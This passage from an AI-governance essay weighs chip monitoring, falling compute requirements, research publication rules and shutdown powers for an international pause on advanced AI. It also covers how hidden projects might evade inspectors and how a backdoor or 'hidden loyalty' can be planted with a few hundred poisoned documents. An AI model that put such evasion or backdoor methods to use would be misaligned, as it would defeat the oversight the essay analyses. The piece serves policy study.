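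The missing 1.5 per cent could still matter. If the world had 10 million H100s, that would be 150,000 chips, and a frontier developer may use little more than 100,000. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with the missing chips would need over a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is partly why it wants the plan to finish within a decade or two.

Finding chips also takes staff. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* says that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces export controls, would still be short of resources even with the $450 million budget requested for 2027. The paper recommends relying on companies and outside auditors for much of the checking.

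### When 16 chips are enough

The main objection is that better methods keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous project needs. For example, MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require inspectors to monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

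Suppose that researchers find ways to reach the same capability with less computation, and that the amount needed falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years:

computation needed = 10²⁴ / *g*ᵗ

MIRI assumes that the compute needed falls threefold each year. After four years the run would need 10²⁴ / 81, or about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, and the 16 chips could do it in about nine days with no inspector watching them. Chips rarely run at full speed, but at half speed the run would still take only 18 days, compared with four years originally.

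The table shows how much depends on *g*. It assumes full speed throughout.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Time 16 H100s would take after four years | Years until they could do it in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 46 days | 4.6 |
| 3-fold | 9 days | 2.9 |
| 10-fold | Under 2 hours | 1.4 |
| 50-fold | 10 seconds | 0.8 |

The result also depends on how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model today, which nobody knows. If it took at least 10²⁷ FLOP, where Aguirre puts his cap, and that requirement fell threefold each year, it would be about nine years before 16 H100s could train such a model in a month.

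### How fast methods are improving

MIRI's threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which found that the efficiency of training methods doubled about every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a post on LessWrong, lists two other estimates of three- or fourfold a year.

Ho has since become less certain about the rate of progress, but more inclined to think it is fast. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), which he wrote, gives a range of estimates from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Companies often keep their training budgets secret, models soon get nearly perfect scores on the tests used to compare them, and most estimates leave out much of the progress in the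 later stages of training. One critic argued that the true rate could be as low as a ninth of what one of Ho's papers had found.

The highest figures also can't hold for long. The table's last row implies that 16 chips will train a near-frontier model in ten seconds, which isn't credible.

A hidden project would mainly be trying to copy what others had already achieved. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least computation any model used to reach each level of capability. It estimates that this amount falls 60-fold each year, but only by giving some capability levels more weight than others on the author's own judgment. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead measured how much models improved with a fixed amount of computation, and the fastest improvement it found was 16 times the slowest.

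*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives the best reason to expect slower progress on small clusters. It attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes save far more computation in large runs than in small ones. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, a modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the older design, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, 26 times as efficient. If this pattern is general, much of the measured progress came from companies using more chips, and a cap on chips would slow the progress that could make the cap less effective.

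However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the trend to runs 100,000 times larger. Better training data may also explain much of the progress, and it can help small projects too. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities and used 3 per cent of the computation. A secret group could train a small model from an existing one in the same way without discovering anything new.

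A threefold fall is therefore a reasonable middle assumption, but the four-year figure is an illustration and not a forecast.

### Lowering the limits

Governments could respond by lowering the limits as methods improve. To keep up with a threefold yearly fall in the computing power needed, MIRI's allowance of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and two after two. After four years it would be a fifth of an H100, roughly the power of a top gaming card. Inspectors would then have to monitor people's home computers, and a plan meant to avoid mass surveillance would start to resemble Bostrom's. MIRI doubts this is possible and considers it morally undesirable.

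Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to two years of ordinary progress. A regulator who revised the limits every year could be too late after such a jump.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold back AI for more than a few months. He suggests tracking and interviewing researchers as one way to enforce them. Barnett works at MIRI, so he is not an independent judge of its treaty, but defenders of chip monitoring accept part of his argument. Aguirre says better methods may require a lower cap on computation or make the amount of computation largely irrelevant. Alexander says a deal like Plan A becomes impossible to verify once a university's equipment can train a dangerous model.

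Their main disagreement is about time. Plan A needs chip monitoring to work for a decade or two while governments slow the search for better methods. MIRI wants a halt that could last several decades, and is much less willing to bet that nobody will find a more efficient method in that time.

### Public research as an early warning

Under Plan A, outsiders could see a dangerous discovery coming. The Planned Obsolescence blog post *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the hope as learning what is scary and then not doing it. In one episode of *AI 2040*, a company comes close to building a model that learns on the job from small amounts of data. Companies and non-profits around the world notice at once and publicly debate the danger that such a model could gain new abilities after passing its safety tests. But any secret project could also read about the discovery.

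*AI 2040 Transparency Plan* compares four options and gives very rough guesses of how much progress in methods would leak to secret projects. The third column below applies those guesses to the earlier example, assuming that methods would otherwise improve threefold a year and that a secret project gets only the share that leaks.

| Option | Share that leaks | Time 16 H100s would take after four years | What it means for researchers |
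|---|---|---|---|
| Publish nearly everything | 67% | 38 days | A public log of their work on the main research computers |
| Publish edited reports | 47% | 93 days | They work inside a guarded site but can go home |
| Keep methods secret | 14% | 13 months | They stay on the site and may not send any information out |
| Stop large-scale research | None | 2 years | They have to find other work |

Even with full publication, about a third of the progress would not leak, because some of it consists of huge datasets that never leave the data centre.

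The AI Futures Project prefers to publish nearly everything because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Officials who can consult only company employees will get biased advice, whereas anyone could use public research to check whether a model was safe. Companies would also have less reason to race for better methods if rivals could copy them immediately. These are good arguments, but in the example, the leak would cut the time a secret project needs to about a tenth of what it would be if the methods stayed secret.

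Plan A would also monitor people, because its public log would record everything researchers did on the research computers. This would be much less intrusive than reading private messages, and it would apply to the chief executive as well as the interns. Still, researchers might avoid risky ideas if the public could see every failed experiment. The AI Futures Project itself worries that companies would avoid safety tests that could make them look bad.

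The log could help expose a hidden loyalty, since outsiders could follow the steps a company took to train its model. The AI Futures Project says this "basically kills" the threat, which seems too confident. No human could look directly at the weights or some of the training data, and Souly and colleagues needed only about 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor. A loyalty planted through the hidden data might leave nothing suspicious in the public record.

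### Restricting publication alone

Governments could instead ban the publication of powerful new methods. Violations would be public, so the ban would be fairly easy to enforce without tracking people or using interviews, job records or private messages.

A ban on publication would, however, do little to stop a researcher from explaining a method to a friend, or a secret team from discovering it independently. The AI Futures Project points out that people can often memorise a new method, which is why its strictest option keeps researchers on site. A ban would also remove the early warning that Plan A relies on, so governments can't fully rely on both the ban and the warning. They could publish safety results and withhold training details, but outsiders often need those details to check the results.

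### Who controls the switch

Chip monitoring has its own dangers even if nobody watches the researchers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that it could expose companies' trade secrets and that governments could use it to suppress legitimate activity. A meter that reports only how much work a chip has done reveals little, but proof of which data and code went into a model reveals much more, unless the system can confirm that a company followed the rules without showing the inspector anything else.

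The power to turn chips off may be a greater risk than the loss of privacy. Under Plan A, either the United States or China could eventually halt work in any licensed data centre. This would help them stop a dangerous project, but it would also let them threaten a hospital, a newspaper or a smaller country that depended on AI. A licence that expires every few weeks gives a regulator similar power, because the regulator can stop work by not renewing it.

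Plan A is meant to limit this power by spreading computing capacity among several countries and requiring companies to share their methods. It would also let people use less advanced models without a record, but would log the sessions of users doing high-risk work, such as research related to engineered pandemics. Alexander admits that a less idealistic government could adopt the controls and leave out the protections. For example, it might ban new models with public weights, as Plan A would after 2030, without making companies publish their research.

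Alexander replies that much of this control already exists. He says that in January 2026 the US government began requiring chipmakers to check their customers' identities and physical security, as part of a policy on selling some chips to China, and that hardly anyone objected. This is a fair answer to people who call any chip regulation dystopian, but a weaker defence of the off switch, because a rule about customer records does not let an official shut down a data centre.

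Chip monitoring also misses much rogue design. An engineer who plants a hidden loyalty in an approved model uses the company's own licensed chips, and the total computation may look normal. Chip monitoring could replace surveillance of people who want to build a forbidden model from scratch, but not checks on people who are already allowed to build models.

### The case for resilience first

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that either kind of restriction is a good basis for policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the knowledge needed to build powerful AI is already widespread and that the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling, so restrictions would be hard to enforce. Restrictions would also concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to continue. Narayanan and Kapoor instead favour resilience, which means making society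 better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whoever causes it. Email filters, for instance, can stop a fraudulent message without anyone knowing which model wrote it.

MIRI sees falling costs as a reason to restrict research as well as chips, but Narayanan and Kapoor see them as a reason not to depend on restrictions at all. They also expect AI to change society gradually, over decades, which would leave time to adapt.

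MIRI answers that some attacks may always be much cheaper than the defence, and gives biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defenders can eventually win, as with computer security, AI may for a time break into systems faster than anyone can repair them. If superintelligence wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to learn from that first failure.

Resilience is a better answer to dangers that society can survive than to a single event that it can't. It works even when nobody has identified the rogue designer. For example, Davidson and his co-authors advise buying an army's robots from several suppliers, which offers some protection whether or not anyone was watching the companies that built them.
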